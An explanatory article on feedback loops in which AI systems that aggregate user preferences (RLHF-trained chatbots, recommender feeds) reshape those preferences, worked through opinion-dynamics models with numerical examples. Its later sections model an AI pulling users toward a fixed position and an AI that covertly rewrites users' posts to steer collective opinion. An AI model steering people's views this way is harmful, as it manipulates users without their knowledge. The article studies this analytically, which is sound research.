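# How AI systems that aggregate user preferences shape the preferences they aggregate

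## How a system that collects preferences can change them

An aggregator is a system that combines many people's preferences or opinions into one output and shows it to them. Examples include chatbots that companies train on user feedback, recommender feeds, and many online consultation tools. Because people see the output before they next state a preference, the aggregator can change the preferences it collects, and over several rounds it may come to measure its own influence. Users' preferences may drift toward a position built into the system or toward the views of the users it weights most heavily, or they may not change.

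Suppose a company asks people which of two answers to the same question is better, and a small majority picks the longer one. The company trains a model on these choices, and its chatbot's answers grow longer. After some months of reading them, a few people come to see length as a sign of care, and the majority for long answers grows in the next round of ratings. The company may conclude that it understood its users the first time, although its own chatbot caused some of the increase. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for text in general. The output of generative AI has started to shape the content on which developers later retrain it, so the systems take in beliefs that they helped to produce.

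### What the systems collect and show

A chatbot developer collects comparisons between answers, or a thumbs up or down on a single answer. The user sees one answer at a time, usually with no sign that other people's ratings shaped it. A recommender feed collects behaviour (clicks, viewing time, shares) and shows each user a ranked list of items. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many papers on recommenders treat the task as showing people whatever they are most likely to engage with, and presume that people also find this most rewarding. A consultation tool collects short statements and votes on them, and shows participants which statements drew wide agreement or how the participants divide into camps, so they know they are seeing a summary of other people's views.

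Chatbot developers commonly turn ratings into behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every output a score, and adjusts it until the scores reproduce the comparisons as well as they can. The developer then trains the chatbot to write outputs that score highly. A formula from choice theory connects scores with choices: people choose somewhat at random, but the chance of a choice grows with the exponential of its value to them. For two answers A and B with scores R(A) and R(B), this gives

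P(A chosen over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If three in four raters pick the long answer over the short one, the gap between the two answers' reward scores is ln 3, about 1.1. If nine in ten pick it after months of reading long answers, the gap doubles to ln 9, about 2.2, but the formula has no term for why the raters changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this among the limits of the approach. Aligning a system with such rewards, they write, assumes that preferences are static and do not depend on context or other people. The fit also combines the choices of raters who disagree into a single score.

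### Preferences, opinions and beliefs

A preference ranks options, such as a long answer over a short one. A factual belief is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. An opinion usually combines the two. For example, an opinion on whether a city should close its centre to cars rests on beliefs about what the closure would do and preferences about the result. The mathematical literature doesn't separate these terms strictly. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) calls the distinction between opinions, beliefs and actions "sometimes blurry", and *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) uses "opinions" to cover preferences, expectations, convictions and sentiments.

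The equations work the same way whether a number between 0 and 100 stands for a belief or a preference, but the meaning of a result differs greatly. Acemoglu and colleagues built their model for beliefs about an unknown true quantity, and they judge an aggregator by its "learning gap", the distance between what the group ends up believing and the average of everyone's original information. A preference for long answers has no true value to compare it with. One can still measure how far a group has moved from its original preferences, but the move is less obviously a loss, because some users may have read long answers and reasonably learned that they like them.

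A starting preference also has no special authority. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their choices from their ideal preferences, their interests and their values, and points out that people can choose mistakenly. So when, in a model of beliefs, an aggregator makes a group less accurate, the result implies at most that an aggregator of preferences gives some people's starting preferences more weight than others'. That may be unfair, but it doesn't show that the resulting preferences are mistaken.

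### Four outcomes that look alike

In a hypothetical example, four users rate how long they would like answers to be on a scale from 0 to 100. They start at 20, 40, 60 and 80, so their average is 50. The table shows four ways their ratings might change once they start using an aggregator. In the first three rows, each user moves halfway toward some target.

| Outcome | Views afterwards | Average |
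|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the system's own position, at 90 | 55, 65, 75, 85 | 70 |
| Pull toward an influential user, the one at 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 |
| Homogenisation around an unchanged average | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 50 |
| Change only in what the system measures | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50, recorded as 60 |

A system has its own position if it pulls users toward a fixed point whatever they report, for instance because its developer has a house style. An influential user is one whose view the aggregator passes on to the others with more than equal weight. Both raise the average, so nobody could tell them apart from the average alone. They differ in how the result depends on the starting views. If all four users had started ten points higher, the average would have ended ten points higher, at 75, with the influential user, but only five points higher with the system's own position. In the second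 case, half of the outcome comes from the system's fixed position and doesn't depend on the users.

Homogenisation is a fall in the spread of views, and it can happen without any change in their average. In the table, the distance between the highest and lowest views falls from 60 to 30 in each of the first three rows. A study that reports only that users became more alike therefore does not show whether anyone steered their views in a particular direction.

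In the last row, nobody's preferences change. The user at 20 gets tired of long answers and stops rating them, which raises the average to 60 for the three who remain. A feed can also give a false picture of preferences when people click an item because it is at the top of the page. Such errors may cause harm, since the developer trains the next version on the faulty record and real users then read its output.

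Even a real change in preferences may have causes other than the system. An induced preference shift is only the part of the change that the system caused. To measure it, a researcher needs to compare people who saw the system's output with people who saw a different output or none.

### The DeGroot model: repeated averaging

Most of the theory on these questions adds an aggregator to one of two older models of how people influence each other, and both are easier to follow with no machine in them. The simpler one began with the social psychologist John French, who wanted a measure of social power. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its general form in 1974, as a procedure by which experts who hold different probabilities could arrive at a common one. Each person revises a view by taking a weighted average of the views held a moment ago by the people he or she listens to, and does so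 again and again:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's view in round t, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention i gives to j. Each person's shares, including the share for their own view, add up to one.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) works through an example with three people, here called Anna, Ben and Carla. In each round, Anna and Carla each move to the average of their own view and Ben's, while Ben moves to the average of all three. Suppose Anna starts at 0, Ben at 70 and Carla at 35. After one round they are at 35, 35 and 52.5, and after three rounds they are at about 37.9, 39.9 and 42.3. Their views converge on 40, which is closer to Ben's starting view than 35, the plain average of the three starting views.

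The final 40 is itself a weighted average of the three starting views, and the weights are the influence shares: how much each person's starting view counts in the outcome once all the feedback has run its course. They follow from the pattern of attention. If the group began its count one round later, it would still end in the same place, and this can hold for every set of starting views only if each person's share equals the attention he or she receives, with each listener's attention multiplied by that listener's own share:

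sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ aᵢⱼ.

For Anna, this is s(Anna) = ½ s(Anna) + ⅓ s(Ben), so her share is two thirds of Ben's, as is Carla's. The shares add up to one, so Ben has 3/7 and Anna and Carla have 2/7 each. As a check, 3/7 of 70 plus 2/7 of 35 is 40.

A person's share depends on how many people listen to them, who those listeners are, and how much attention the person gives to others. If Carla stops listening to Ben and keeps her own view, while the others listen as before, all three end at her view of 35. Her share rises from 2/7 to 1, and Ben's falls to 0 even though Anna listens to him as much as before. If Anna also refuses to move, Ben ends at 17.5, halfway between Anna and Carla, and his starting view again has no effect on the result.

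The group reaches a common view under two fairly mild conditions: a chain of listening connects everyone to everyone else, and the views do not cycle, as they would between two people who each adopted the other's last view. The model's chief weakness as a description of people is that disagreement always disappears when these conditions hold. When a DeGroot model predicts homogenisation, its prediction therefore only repeats one of its assumptions. The psychologist Robert Abelson made this point in the 1960s, when he asked what on earth one would have to assume to get the lasting divisions that surveys of real communities find.

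### The Friedkin-Johnsen model: averaging with an anchor

Friedkin and Johnsen answered by letting whatever formed a person's first view go on acting on it. In the form most used today, each person keeps some weight k on the original view, whatever others say, and averages with the rest:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − kᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + kᵢ xᵢ(0).

The weight k is called anchoring. If k is 0 for everyone, the equation is DeGroot's, and a person whose k is 1 never changes their opinion.

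If Anna, Ben and Carla have the same pattern of attention and the same starting views as before, and each has k = ½, their views settle at about 17.9 for Anna, 53.8 for Ben and 41.3 for Carla. These values come from solving three equations, one per person, for the views that another round would leave unchanged. The three views have moved closer together but remain well apart. Each final view is a different mixture of the starting views. Anna's is 28/39 her own, 9/39 Ben's and 2/39 Carla's, and Carla's influence reaches her only through Ben.

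Because the group no longer reaches a single shared view, Friedkin measured influence by a person's average weight in everyone's final view. By that measure Ben has 5/13 (about 38 per cent) and the others have 4/13 each (about 31 per cent), a smaller gap than the 43 to 29 per cent in DeGroot's model. The gap shrinks because a person's position in the network matters less when people hold on to their own views. As anchoring falls toward zero, the shares return to DeGroot's.

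Friedkin and Johnsen valued the model because its single mechanism could produce both conformity and lasting conflict, which sociologists had tended to explain with rival theories. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* notes that experiments have validated the model for small and medium-sized groups, unlike many similar models. Those groups are very different from millions of people who read the same chatbot and never meet, and Mossel and Tamuz warn that models of this family have very limited implications for real life and work at most as allegories. Such models are better at showing which outcomes a given pattern of attention could produce than at predicting how far a particular group of users will move.

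### When a large group averages well

DeGroot's procedure is naive because people who use it count the same information again each time they hear it. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) asked when it still leads a large group to the truth. They assumed that everyone starts with an independent estimate of some quantity, which may be too high or too low by chance but is right on average. They proved that the group's final belief approaches the true value as the group grows if and only if the largest share of influence held by any one person shrinks to zero.

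This happens for the same reason that large samples are reliable. The error in the final belief is the sum of the individual errors, each multiplied by that person's share of influence. If v is the largest variance of any single estimate, the variance of the final belief is at most v times the largest share, so it approaches zero as that share does. If one person keeps a third of the influence however many others join, a third of that person's error stays in the result.

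Ben is such a person. Suppose the group of three grows into a star, where each newcomer divides attention equally between Ben and themselves, and Ben listens to everyone equally. When attention is mutual and equally divided, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people they listen to, including themselves. In a group of n, Ben's share of the influence is therefore n/(3n − 2). His share is 3/7 in a group of three and still just over a third in a group of a thousand, where each of the others has less than 0.1 per cent. Golub and Jackson show that a small group does the same damage if everyone else gives it, directly or through others, an amount of attention that does not shrink as the population grows.

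The theorem offers less protection when the views are preferences, because it assumes that all the starting estimates scatter around the same value, whereas groups of users often want different things. Among a million users, for example, 100,000 heavy users might want answers at 80 on the length scale and the other 900,000 at 40. Counting everyone equally gives 44. If the heavy users together hold half of the influence, the outcome is 60, even though none of them has a share above 0.0005 per cent. Checking Golub and Jackson's condition would not reveal this, because it concerns only the largest individual share, so for preferences one has to add up the shares of whole groups.

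People who begin with no view at all cause a further difficulty. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016)

, shows that the outcome may then reflect only a fraction of the group's information, even in networks that pass Golub and Jackson's test. Users who have never thought about how long an answer should be are in a similar position, and they may take their first view from the chatbot.

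An aggregator that everyone consults has the same position as Ben in the star. Unlike Ben, a system that only averages has no starting view of its own to spread, so the users it weights most influence the others through it.

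## Models of a system that only averages what users say

Acemoglu and colleagues added an aggregator to the DeGroot model. The aggregator can change the view on which a group settles, even though everything it shows people came from them. This is because its average may give some people's views more weight than others' and because people keep talking to each other after reading it.

### Two update rules

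Let y(t) be the aggregator's output in round t. At each update, the aggregator keeps part of its last output and takes the rest from a weighted average of what people currently think:

y(t+1) = r y(t) + (1 − r) Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(t).

The training weight wᵢ is person i's share of this average, and these weights add up to one. They may be unequal because some people write more than others, because their posts get more attention, or because the developer deliberately reweights the data. The memory r sets how quickly the aggregator updates. With r = 0.9, nine tenths of each output is the previous output, so the aggregator responds slowly when views change.

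People then combine the output with what they hear from each other:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − bᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + bᵢ y(t).

The sum is DeGroot's average, as before, and the reliance bᵢ is the weight that person i gives to the aggregator. Someone with b = 0.3 takes 30 per cent of their new view from the aggregator and 70 per cent from ordinary conversation.

The starting point matters. The aggregator's first output is the weighted average of everyone's original views, and people have one round of conversation before they read it.

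Mathematically, the aggregator is one more member of the group. If people would have reached a common view without it, they also reach one with it, provided that r is strictly between 0 and 1, at least one person relies on the aggregator, and nobody relies on it completely. Agreement follows from the assumptions, as in any DeGroot model, so the useful result is which view people end up sharing.

### Where the final view comes from

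One can work out the influence shares by tracing the final view backward. A fraction r of any output came from the aggregator's previous output, and the rest came from users in proportion to their training weights. A fraction bᵢ of person i's view came from the aggregator, and the rest came from the people i listens to. For every step that this trail spends at the aggregator, it spends on average zᵢ steps at person i, where

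z = (1 − r)(w + wM + wM² + wM³ + …).

Here w is the list of training weights, and M is the table of attention shares aᵢⱼ with each person's row multiplied by 1 − bᵢ. Each further term adds another round of conversation between two visits to the aggregator. The terms shrink because the trail may return to the aggregator at any step. Acemoglu and colleagues write the same sum as a matrix inverse.

The trail ends at the first round, when the aggregator's output is an average of original views and people have talked once. With A for the full table of attention shares and x(0) for the list of original views, this gives

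final view = (w + zA) x(0) / (1 + Σᵢ zᵢ).

Each user's influence share is the number that multiplies their original view. The users' shares add up to one, so an aggregator of this kind has no share of its own and can only redistribute influence among its users.

### A majority and a minority

To see who gains, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into two groups whose members talk mostly among themselves. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and two people are five times as likely to be linked if they belong to the same group. Majority members then give 10/11 of their attention to the majority, and minority members give 5/7 of theirs to the minority.

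The majority makes up two thirds of the population, but without an aggregator its influence share is 22/29, or 0.76. Its members have more people like themselves to talk to, so each has eleven links for every seven a minority member has, and influence here is proportional to links, as in the star network around Ben.

We now add an aggregator, with b = 0.3 for everyone and r = 0.5. If the majority supplies 90 per cent of the training weight, the trail spends about 1.39 steps in the majority and 0.28 in the minority for each step at the aggregator. The majority's influence share is then (0.90 + 1.34)/2.67, or 0.84. If the majority supplies its fair two thirds of the training weight, its influence share is 0.71.

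| Majority's training weight | Majority's influence share | Distance from equal weight per person (0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The same system can worsen the network's distortion or correct it. When both groups rely on the aggregator equally, the final share lies between the share without an aggregator and the training weight, and in this example it lies 58 per cent of the way toward the training weight. For the final share to reach exactly 0.67, the aggregator has to give the majority less than its fair share, to offset the extra influence the majority gets from conversation. Any training weight between 0.44 and 0.76 improves on having no aggregator. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such an interval exists for every two-group population whose links and habits of use the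 developer knows.

They also show that a strong tilt toward the majority is always harmful when the groups rely on the aggregator equally. For groups in a ratio of two to one, a training weight above 0.80 makes the outcome worse than with no aggregator at every level of segregation, and the outcome gets worse as segregation rises. The limit is 0.80 because the majority's share without an aggregator approaches that figure as the groups near complete separation, so a higher weight can only push the share further up.

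### Why the speed of updating matters

A developer will rarely know who talks to whom, or which users take the output seriously. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weight improves on having no aggregator for every population in a range. They find that some range of weights does so when the memory r is above a threshold, but that not even a narrow range does when r is below it. They prove that the threshold is at least one half.

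The theorem covers a wide range of possible populations, in which each group's reliance may take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. When one group is twice the size of the other, the range of segregation must start above 4 and extend beyond 40, where 40 means that links within a group are forty times as likely as links between groups. Acemoglu and colleagues note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

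Under the bounds in the proof, with a segregation of 41 and r = 0.5, no single training weight for the majority lets the aggregator help both when only the minority uses it and when only the majority uses it and follows it almost completely. In the first case, the majority dominates the outcome because its members hear almost only each other, so the aggregator helps only if the majority's weight is below about 0.13. In the second case, the minority holds on to its own view and the aggregator passes that view on to everyone else, so it helps only if the majority's weight is above about 0.89.

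The two limits move closer together as the aggregator updates more slowly. If segregation can be anywhere between 5 and 41, they meet when r is about 0.98, so the aggregator would have to keep about 98 per cent of its previous output in each round of conversation. This is much stricter than the general proof's requirement of "one half or higher".

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the result by feedback. Current views already reflect how people in each group reinforce one another, and an aggregator that follows those views closely feeds the distortion back to them. But this is only part of the explanation. If both groups rely on the aggregator equally, a training weight of two thirds for the majority improves the outcome at any updating speed and any level of segregation, because the final share then lies between two thirds and the higher share that the network alone would produce. Fast updating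 can make every choice of weights fail only if the groups may rely on the aggregator unequally. Even a developer who knows which group relies on it more may then find no weight that works for every possible level of segregation. For example, if r = 0.5 and only the majority uses the aggregator, following it almost completely, the majority's training weight must be above about 0.89 when segregation is 41, as before, but below about 0.83 when segregation is 5.

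Slow updating is also an incomplete remedy. As r approaches 1, the influence shares approach the training weights. The aggregator's first output summarises views it has not yet affected, and a system with a long memory repeats that summary until everyone has moved to it. This helps if the weights in the summary were right. When r rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the majority's share falls from 0.71 to 0.68 if its training weight is two thirds, which is an improvement. If its training weight is 0.90, its share rises from 0.84 to 0.88. The remedy also requires a record of what people thought before they used the system, and a company that starts collecting ratings from people who have used chatbots for years has no such record.

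### Favouring the minority

Since conversation alone favours the majority, a developer might give the minority more than half of the training weight. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the effect of this weighting depends on segregation, assuming that both groups have the same, fairly low reliance. The table applies this result to the two groups above, with b = 0.1, r = 0.5 and a training weight of 0.40 for the majority.

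| Links within a group, relative to links across | Majority's share without aggregator | Majority's share with aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 5 times as likely | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 50 times as likely | 0.80 | 0.51 |

When the groups mix freely, there is nothing to correct, so the extra weight for the minority distorts the outcome. At a segregation of 5, the correction brings the outcome within a hundredth of the target. At 50, it overshoots so far that the outcome is worse than with no aggregator. Groups that hardly talk to each other get most of each other's views through the aggregator, so its weights have a larger effect. A correction that works in one population may therefore fail in another, even if people use the system in the same way.

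### Separate aggregators for separate topics

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare the single aggregator with several local ones, such as local newspapers, professional bodies, or AI models that a community trains on its own material. This version has two topics. Each group has first-hand information about one of them and starts with a view of zero on the other. The target for each topic is the average view of the informed group, so ideally that group would have all the influence on it.

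If each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does, both topics end closer to their targets than they would without any aggregator, at any updating speed. In the running example, suppose that r = 0.5 and each group gives a weight of 0.3 to its own aggregator and 0.1 to the other group's. The majority's influence share on its own topic then rises from 0.76 to 0.88, and the minority's share on its own topic rises from 0.24 to 0.56.

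A single aggregator that uses the same training weights for both topics must do worse than the local aggregators on at least one of them. If the majority's influence share is S on both topics, the outcome misses the target by 1 − S on the majority's topic and by S on the minority's, so the two errors always add up to one. The local aggregators' errors in the example are 0.12 and 0.44, which add up to 0.56.

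The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. The local aggregators draw on exactly the people who are informed, while the single aggregator cannot vary its weights by topic. The theorem does not cover a large system that gives more weight to doctors on medicine and to residents on local traffic, though somebody would still have to decide who is informed.

### Equal weight as a value judgement

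In the single-topic model, weighting everyone equally is best because each person's original information about the true value is independent and equally accurate. That reason doesn't apply if the numbers stand for preferences, such as how long people would like answers to be. The only basis for the benchmark of 0.67 is then the judgment that each person's starting preference should count equally.

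Many people would accept that principle, but it is a value judgement that the mathematics does not support. Someone who thinks heavy users should count for more could see the aggregator that gives the majority 0.84 as an improvement, if the heavy users are in the majority. In the version with local aggregators, the question of who is informed becomes one of whose preferences ought to count, for instance whether a street's residents should have more say over closing it than people who drive through. The influence shares do not depend on the answer, since they only describe whose starting views determined the outcome.

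### A platform that predicts each user

A recommender feed predicts what each user thinks or wants rather than showing everyone the same average. *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) studies how such a platform affects opinions if its predictions are perfectly accurate.

These models build on performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory about predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a shop may recommend a product because it predicts that a customer will like it, and the customer may buy it because of the recommendation. The shop then retrains its system on the purchase. The process is performatively stable once retraining on new data produces the model already in use. At that point, the predictions match what people do, but the developer can't tell from the match whether the system described people's opinions or helped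 to produce them.

In the model, everyone has an innate opinion, the one they would hold without influence from the platform or other people. In each round, people first form a starting view that gives weight b to the platform's prediction and weight 1 − b to their innate opinion. They then talk to each other as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but with this starting view as their anchor. Finally, the platform observes the resulting opinions and uses them as its predictions for the next round.

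Suppose two people have innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, and each gives half of the weight to the other's view during conversation. Without a platform, they settle at 0.40 and 0.60. Now suppose the platform predicts both of them perfectly, with b = 0.5. Its first predictions are their innate opinions, so the first round also ends at 0.40 and 0.60. In the second round, each person starts halfway between their innate opinion and the new prediction, at 0.30 and 0.70. Conversation again reduces the distance between them to a third of its starting value, so they end at about 0.43 and 0.57. After further rounds they settle at 0.44 and 0.56.

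The opinions homogenise while their average stays at 0.50. The platform adds no content of its own. It carries the compromise from one conversation into the next, where the two people compromise again. If nobody listened to anyone else, a perfect predictor would return each person's own opinion to them and no opinion would change.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average stays fixed and the spread falls as reliance rises, if everyone in the network has the same number of links, the same reliance and the same openness to others. When reliance is unequal, the average can change. If the person at 0.2 ignores the platform while the person at 0.8 keeps b = 0.5, they settle at 0.35 and 0.50, and the average falls to 0.425. Both people have moved toward the one who doesn't use the platform, even though every prediction was accurate.

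A variant based on the DeGroot model gives this effect an exact form. If people talk until they agree, and everyone receives as much attention in total as they give, the final view is

Σᵢ (1 − bᵢ) xᵢ* / Σᵢ (1 − bᵢ),

where xᵢ* is person i's innate opinion. A person with b = 0 has ten times the influence of a person with b = 0.9. As with the single aggregator when only one group used it, a system with no view of its own can move its users toward the people who rely on it least.

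### How much reliance consensus requires

Wu and colleagues also prove that everyone's final opinion approaches the same value as b approaches 1 for all users, provided that everyone gives some weight to others in conversation and some to their own starting view. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus*, a plain-language account by two of the researchers, presents this as consensus in networks where older models predict lasting disagreement. The account leaves out how much reliance the theorem requires. In the two-person example, b = 0.9 still leaves opinions of about 0.486 and 0.514. Full consensus requires b = 1, where people start each round from the platform's prediction and give no weight to their innate opinion, which is what keeps people apart in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The more relevant result for real platforms is probably that differences shrink gradually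 as reliance grows.

### Influence between strangers

In a second version of the model, the platform knows the opinions of only some users. It predicts those users' opinions perfectly and assigns their average to everyone else. Wu and colleagues prove that a change in one observed user's innate opinion then changes the final opinion of any unobserved user who gives the platform some weight, even one who never listens to other people. For example, if such a user has an innate opinion of 0 and b = 0.5, and the observed users' final opinions average 0.6, the user's final opinion is 0.3.

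ELLIS Institute Tübingen illustrates this kind of link with shopping. If someone looks at five products on Amazon and buys a laptop, a stranger who views the same five products the next day is likely to see a recommendation for that laptop. Because the platform combines information across people, it can homogenise opinions through its own averaging as well as through conversation.

Wu and colleagues checked their results in a simulation with data from the online social network Pokec. They took 2,163 connected users, scored what these users had written about smoking in their profiles, and used the scores as innate opinions. The simulated platform observed 80 per cent of the users and retrained 30 times. Wu and colleagues compared perfect prediction with a simple average, a linear regression and a small neural network. The spread of opinions fell with all four methods, and they describe it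 as approaching zero.

Only the network and the initial scores in this simulation came from real people. The simulated users followed equations in which they gave the platform's prediction an average weight of about 0.9 and each other only about 0.1. The simulation provides no evidence that real users rely on a feed this much. It shows that the homogenisation also occurs in an irregular network and with imperfect predictions, neither of which the proofs cover. In the additional runs on influence between strangers, opinions sometimes failed to settle with the neural network. Wu and colleagues leave this for further study.

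Wu and colleagues also consider a platform that predicts one user's opinion inaccurately. Suppose three people have innate opinions of 0, and each gives half the weight to the other two in conversation. The platform always predicts 1 for the first person, who has b = 0.5, and the second person ignores the platform. If the third person also ignores it, the second person's opinion ends at 0.10. If the third has b = 0.9 and receives accurate predictions, the second person's opinion ends at 0.14, because those predictions carry the first person's shift into later rounds. In the Pokec simulation, the platform steered a tenth of the users toward 1, and the opinion of a user who ignored the platform drifted further from its starting point with further retraining. Wu and colleagues conclude that standard methods for estimating a platform's influence may underestimate it.

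## Models with a fixed position, held by the system or by some users

A developer may also build a position of its own into an aggregator. Suppose the developer wants answers at 80 on the length scale and sets every output to 0.95 times the users' average plus 0.05 times 80. The equations would be the same if the system had no position but gave a training weight of 0.05 to a user who is at 80 and never changes their mind, and 0.95 to the average of everyone else.

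Researchers call such a fixed source a stubborn agent. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, write that stubborn agents might represent opinion leaders, political parties or media sources. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* similarly allows the view that anchors a person in the Friedkin-Johnsen model to come from the media instead of the person's own past. The same analysis therefore covers both a system that pulls users toward its own position and a user who pulls the others toward theirs. The cases still differ because a developer can edit the system's target position but can only reduce a stubborn user's weight in training.

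### Users without anchoring end at the fixed position

*Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) assumes that people dislike disagreeing with their contacts and departing from their original view. A number K sets how much departing from the original view matters to a person. A person with d contacts minimises their total discomfort by adopting Friedkin and Johnsen's average, with anchoring k = K/(d + K). Someone with four contacts and K = 1 has k = 0.2. An infinite K makes a person fully stubborn, and any smaller positive K makes them partially stubborn.

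Ghaderi and Srikant prove that everyone's final view is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' original views, and that other people's original views have no effect. Tracing a view backward from listener to source, as with the aggregator that only averages, shows why. The trail stops when it reaches an original view that someone is holding on to. A stubborn agent's weight in a person's final view is the probability that the trail from that person stops at that agent.

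If there is only one stubborn agent, and everyone hears it directly or through others, the whole group eventually adopts its position. Its influence share is 1, however little weight it has in any one round. The same happens if one user is only slightly anchored to his or her original view and nobody else is anchored at all.

The weight affects only the speed. Suppose that b = 0.2 for everyone, that the aggregator has no memory, and that conversation leaves the average unchanged. The new average is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the output, which works out as

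average(t+1) = 0.99 × average(t) + 0.01 × 80.

Each round closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap, so about 69 rounds close half of the original gap (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). Users who started at 40 are then at 60, and they approach 80 in the long run.

If a round is a day, 69 rounds take ten weeks. If a round is a new chatbot version every six months, they take more than 34 years, and many other things would change people's views in that time. Memory slows the process further, and with r = 0.9 the same system needs about 200 rounds to close half of the gap. Slow updating, which could improve the outcome when the aggregator had no position, only delays it here.

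Without an aggregator, one stubborn user usually shifts a large group much more slowly than an aggregator with a fixed position would, because the position of an aggregator that everyone reads has the same weight in a group of any size. If 1,000 people all listen to each other equally and one never moves, the others need about 690 rounds to move halfway to that person's position. If they stand in a ring and each listens only to the two people beside them, the others need on the order of 100,000 rounds.

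### Anchoring stops the pull part way

If every user has some anchoring, a trail can also stop at a user's own original view. With equal anchoring, it stops there with probability k at each step and at the developer's target with probability 0.01(1 − k). The average therefore ends this fraction of the way to the target:

0.01(1 − k) / (k + 0.01(1 − k)).

The table applies the formula to users who start at an average of 40, with the target still at 80.

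| Anchoring k | Share of the gap closed | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 59.9 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 46.4 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 41.5 |

The outcome depends on the strength of the anchoring relative to the pull, so weak anchoring is enough to resist a weak pull. But anchoring may itself depend on the network. In Ghaderi and Srikant's formula, a person with K = 1 has k = 0.2 with four contacts and k = 0.01 with 99. If that person still relied on the aggregator to the same degree, the extra contacts would raise the system's effect from 4 per cent of the gap to 50 per cent.

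Experiments on small and medium-sized groups support the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which is a reason to take the lower rows of the table more seriously than the first. But the experiments don't show which row applies to people who consult a chatbot every day for years, and the values in the rows differ by a factor of more than twenty.

### Stubborn parties who disagree

Suppose that ordinary users have no anchoring to their starting views but hear two fixed positions. In each round, 1 per cent of what they take in comes from the system's target at 80, 3 per cent comes from a small group of campaigners who never move from 20, and the rest comes from other ordinary users. Because the campaigners have three times the system's weight, the ordinary users' average settles at ¾ of 20 plus ¼ of 80, which is 35. Doubling both weights would bring users there sooner but would not change the result. The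 average settles at 35 whatever the ordinary users' starting views, even if they all start at 60.

When people hear the parties to different degrees, they also reach different views. Ghaderi and Srikant analyse people in a line who listen only to their neighbours. With four people, and fully stubborn ones at the ends holding 0 and 100, the two in the middle settle at 33 and 67. If the person who starts at 0 is only partly stubborn (K = 1), the four settle at 25, 50, 75 and 100. The less stubborn person's own view shifts, and they also have less influence on the people in between.

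These views settle because everyone averages the views of all their contacts in every round. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues assume that people meet one contact at a time, at random, and prove that views then never settle if the stubborn agents disagree. In their simplest case, one person repeatedly meets one of two stubborn agents, chosen at random, whose views are 0 and 1, and moves halfway toward that agent's view each time. In the long run, this person's view is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of ½. If the person moves only a tenth of the way each time, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is 0.11 instead of 0.29.

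A researcher who surveyed these people twice could therefore find large changes in opinion even though neither source had changed its message. The long-run averages are steadier and follow the same rule as before. In the line of four, the two people in the middle again average a third and two thirds of the way across. For large networks in which people mix quickly and few links lead to stubborn agents, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues prove that most people have nearly the same long-run average, though they may disagree at any given moment.

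Some consultation tools ask for a yes or no, which makes averaging impossible. In the voter model, which covers such choices, one person at each step copies the answer of a randomly chosen contact. Yildiz, Ozdaglar and colleagues added stubborn people, who never change their answer, in *Binary opinion dynamics with stubborn agents* (2013). The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) reports that even a few stubborn people, divided equally between the two answers, can prevent both consensus and a stable majority. According to *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (2012), earlier work on simple networks found that the distribution of outcomes depends on the number of stubborn people, not on the size of the population.

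### An AI that edits what users say to each other

A system can also introduce its position while it passes messages between users. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model a platform on which an AI rewrites people's posts before others read them, or adds context that changes how others understand them. Opinions run from 0 to 1. If the writer's view is x, readers perceive

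m x + (1 − m) q,

where m is the share of the view that the AI passes on unchanged and q is its own position. Readers then update as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except that they average these altered views. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" with a persistent opinion. The system in the earlier table had the same effect on the average as an editor with m = 0.99.

If all users start at x0 and have the same anchoring, the view that another round would leave unchanged is

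x = [k x0 + (1 − k)(1 − m) q] / [1 − (1 − k) m].

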